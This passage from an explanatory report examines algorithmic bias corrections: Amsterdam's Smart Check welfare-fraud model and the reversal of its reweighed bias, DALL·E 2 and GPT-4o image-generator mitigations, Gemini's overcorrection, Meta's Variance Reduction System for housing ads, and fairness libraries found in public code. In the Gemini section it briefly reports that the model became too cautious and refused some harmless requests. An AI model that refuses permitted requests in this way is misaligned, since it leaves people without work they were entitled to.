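| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap between the groups is 4 points on the city's measure (second row) and 18 points on the ordinary false positive rate (third row). The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. The model could therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, which narrowed the gap on the city's measure. In the last row the disparity is reversed, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city preferred its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

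The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

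To correct the model, the city reweighed its training data, much as the bank did in the loan example. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among applicants who did not warrant investigation. On the pre-pilot applications, the reweighed model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

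The correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A trade-off was likely, because reweighing gave the model no new information about anyone. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in considering such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, though, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

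Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighing might help people with a migration background on average and still leave the model unfair to, for example, women with a migration background. The city's bias analysis had not covered parents.

Before the pilot, the city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the model was better than staff at selecting applications for investigation.

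In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighed model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, and they were about as likely to find something as under the caseworkers. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to using caseworkers, whose own decisions it had found to be biased.

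### Why the pilot doesn't identify the cause

It is tempting to conclude that reweighing overcorrected. That is possible, but several other things were different or wrong at the same time.

The populations differed. The training records came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, the pre-pilot applications were one to two years old by the time of the pilot, and the pilot covered everyone who applied that summer. Reweighing corrects the link between group and label in the training data. If that link was different among the new applicants, the same weights could be too strong, too weak, or push in the wrong direction.

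The threshold was another problem. The model flagged scores above 0.56, but its scores were based on training data in which about half the cases were positive. Suppose that 7% of all applicants really needed investigating, and that they differed from the training population only in their share of positive cases. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%, so many of the people just above the threshold would not need investigating.

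Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, but treats the reversal of the bias as a separate problem. The two could be connected, because a lower threshold can add more wrong flags in one group than in another. If many Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate had scores just above 0.56, the low threshold would have affected them most.

Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of each sex, a difference of 22% or more would appear by chance roughly one time in five. The true counts may make chance a less likely explanation. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of each sex, such a difference would appear only about one time in 20.

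The city could have separated these causes by running the original and reweighed models on the same new applications and investigating everyone whom either model flagged. The published comparison is instead between the reweighed model's results in the pilot and the original model's results on older applications. The accounts also differ on whether the caseworkers provided a baseline. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications.

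The data are also imperfect. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of the figures it gave them for the reweighed model differed from those in its own bias report.

Smart Check is therefore weak evidence against reweighing and no direct evidence about augmentation, since the city didn't add any examples. It is much better evidence that corrections need testing on new applications, because this one passed on the applications that had revealed the bias but failed on the next ones. An experiment that splits one dataset at random can't detect that kind of failure. Adding synthetic applicants would carry the same risk, because that method also relies on old records to represent future applicants.

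### Image generators

Developers of image generators have to decide what mix of people they want their systems to show. A welfare application eventually gets a decision, however subjective, but a request for a picture of a firefighter has no correct answer about the firefighter's sex or race. Most of the evidence about developers' corrections for bias comes from the companies themselves.

In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this unexpectedly increased gender bias. When asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the image captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data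 showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased.

OpenAI corrected this by weighting the remaining images. It trained a small classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each image the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images similar to those the filters removed therefore count for more. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

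Unlike the weights used in Amsterdam, these weights only restore the mix that existed before filtering. They need no group labels, but they leave the original bias in place. OpenAI said that even a perfect correction would have returned the model to drawing more men than women as chief executives, and called bias in the original data a harder problem outside the scope of this work.

That July, OpenAI added a correction that ran when people used the model. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the correction applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. Users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

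DALL·E 2 thus combined two corrections, one for the imbalance that the filters had added and another that affected whatever bias remained. But OpenAI didn't publish results for each correction alone and for both together, so the case shows only that its developers considered the first one insufficient.

Google's Gemini shows how a correction at this stage can go too far. In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini app, Google stopped the app from creating pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

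Varying the people shown is reasonable when a request is for "someone walking a dog", but it is a mistake when the request is for a specific historical group. A test that only counted how many kinds of people appeared would have scored the faulty pictures highly. Developers therefore also need to measure whether the model leaves requests unchanged when there is nothing to correct.

A year later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported measures of both kinds for its new image generator and for DALL·E 3, the successor to DALL·E 2. The first three rows of the table cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor". The last row covers prompts like "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation.

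| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave both men and women in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Pictures with the expected characteristics | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o produced more variety and made fewer historical errors than the older model, so variety and historical accuracy don't have to conflict. But GPT-4o is also a different kind of model that follows instructions better, which may explain the improvement more than any fairness method does. Men still made up nearly four-fifths of the individuals it drew. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to later stages of training, which would come close to augmentation, but there were no results from this plan.

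### Meta's housing ads

Meta's correction is the best measured of these cases because outsiders could switch it on and off. The US Justice Department had alleged that the audience Meta's algorithms selected for housing ads differed in its mix of sex and estimated race from the audience eligible to see them. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System to narrow the difference.

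While an ad is running, Meta's system compares each group's share of the ad's views with that group's share of all ad views among eligible users. If men received 40% of the ad's views and should have received 50%, the "variance" is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. It receives a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement for the ad as a whole, but not the user's sex or race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

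The settlement set targets for how many ads must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse, which Meta pays to check compliance, reported results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Among housing ads with over 1,000 views, 95.1% were within 10% of the right mix by sex (target 91.7%), and 85.5% were within 10% by estimated race (target 81.0%). These figures show that Meta met its targets, but not how much the correction changed who saw the ads.

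In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the change by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services other than housing. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

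Imana and colleagues had to estimate Meta's target mix from the average of the corrected ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. The change in who saw the ads is more direct evidence. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the people who saw an ad for a hair product were Black. When they declared it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43% or 44%.

With Meta's system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost advertisers 12% more. The ad for the hair product reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons, which is levelling down. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the ad's budget. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so fairness didn't require that loss.

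Imana and colleagues also identified weaknesses in the settlement's measure. Because it counts views instead of people, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. They don't show that Meta did this.

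Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of the people who saw it were Black, which was closer to the uncorrected result than to the result for housing ads. The system appears to have worked much better for housing ads, where the court-approved settlement required a specific result, although the researchers tested only this one ad, three times for each category.

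Meta's case supports the laboratory finding that correcting a model's outputs can reliably close a chosen gap without retraining. It also shows a drawback that accuracy scores would not capture, and who is affected by it. It doesn't show whether better training data would have reduced the correction needed.

### What developers' code shows

Two studies from 2025 looked at fairness tools in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They found 1,885 candidates, of which 204 actually used one. About 71% of the 204 were tutorials or other learning exercises, and only 60 addressed a practical problem, such as credit approval or keeping patients in care.

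| Where projects used a fairness library | Share of the 204 projects |
|---|---|
| On the data | 66% |
| During training | 63% |
| On the model's outputs | 43% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most projects used the libraries at several stages. The counts include measuring bias as well as reducing it, so they don't show that most developers combine corrections. One project that Das and colleagues cite as an example of work on the data called only a file-conversion function. Among methods that reduce bias, in-processing was the most common.

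Developers may also try several methods separately rather than combining them. Das and colleagues reproduce code from a credit-scoring project that used both in-processing and post-processing. In that code, the two post-processing methods, reject-option classification and the equalized-odds correction, each appear to adjust the predictions of ordinary models, not the output of the in-processing method. The project would count towards two stages even though it compares separate methods.

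The number of practical projects has grown, but Das and colleagues note that so has the number of machine-learning projects overall, so fairness tools may not have become relatively more popular. They also read 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries, in which developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting and often asked which method to use.

*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 fairness tools. Thirty could only measure bias, and 32 could also reduce it. Developers had updated only 32% of the tools within the past year. About half of those updated tools offered in-processing, and slightly fewer offered pre-processing. Only 10 of the 62 supported language models. The available methods included data augmentation and synthetic data, but their availability doesn't show that anyone uses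 them.

Public code is a poor guide to what banks, employers and governments do, because most of them keep their code private. Das and colleagues also excluded practical projects with a single contributor. Readers of a repository can rarely tell whether an organisation deployed the model, whether the correction still worked on new people, or whether somebody later removed it. For example, nobody could have learned from Amsterdam's code alone that the bias reversed in the pilot.

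A search for fairness libraries is especially likely to miss augmentation, because a developer can swap "he" and "she" with a few lines of ordinary code or generate extra photographs with a general-purpose image model. Augmentation could therefore be much more common in practice than these studies suggest, or it could be hardly used at all.
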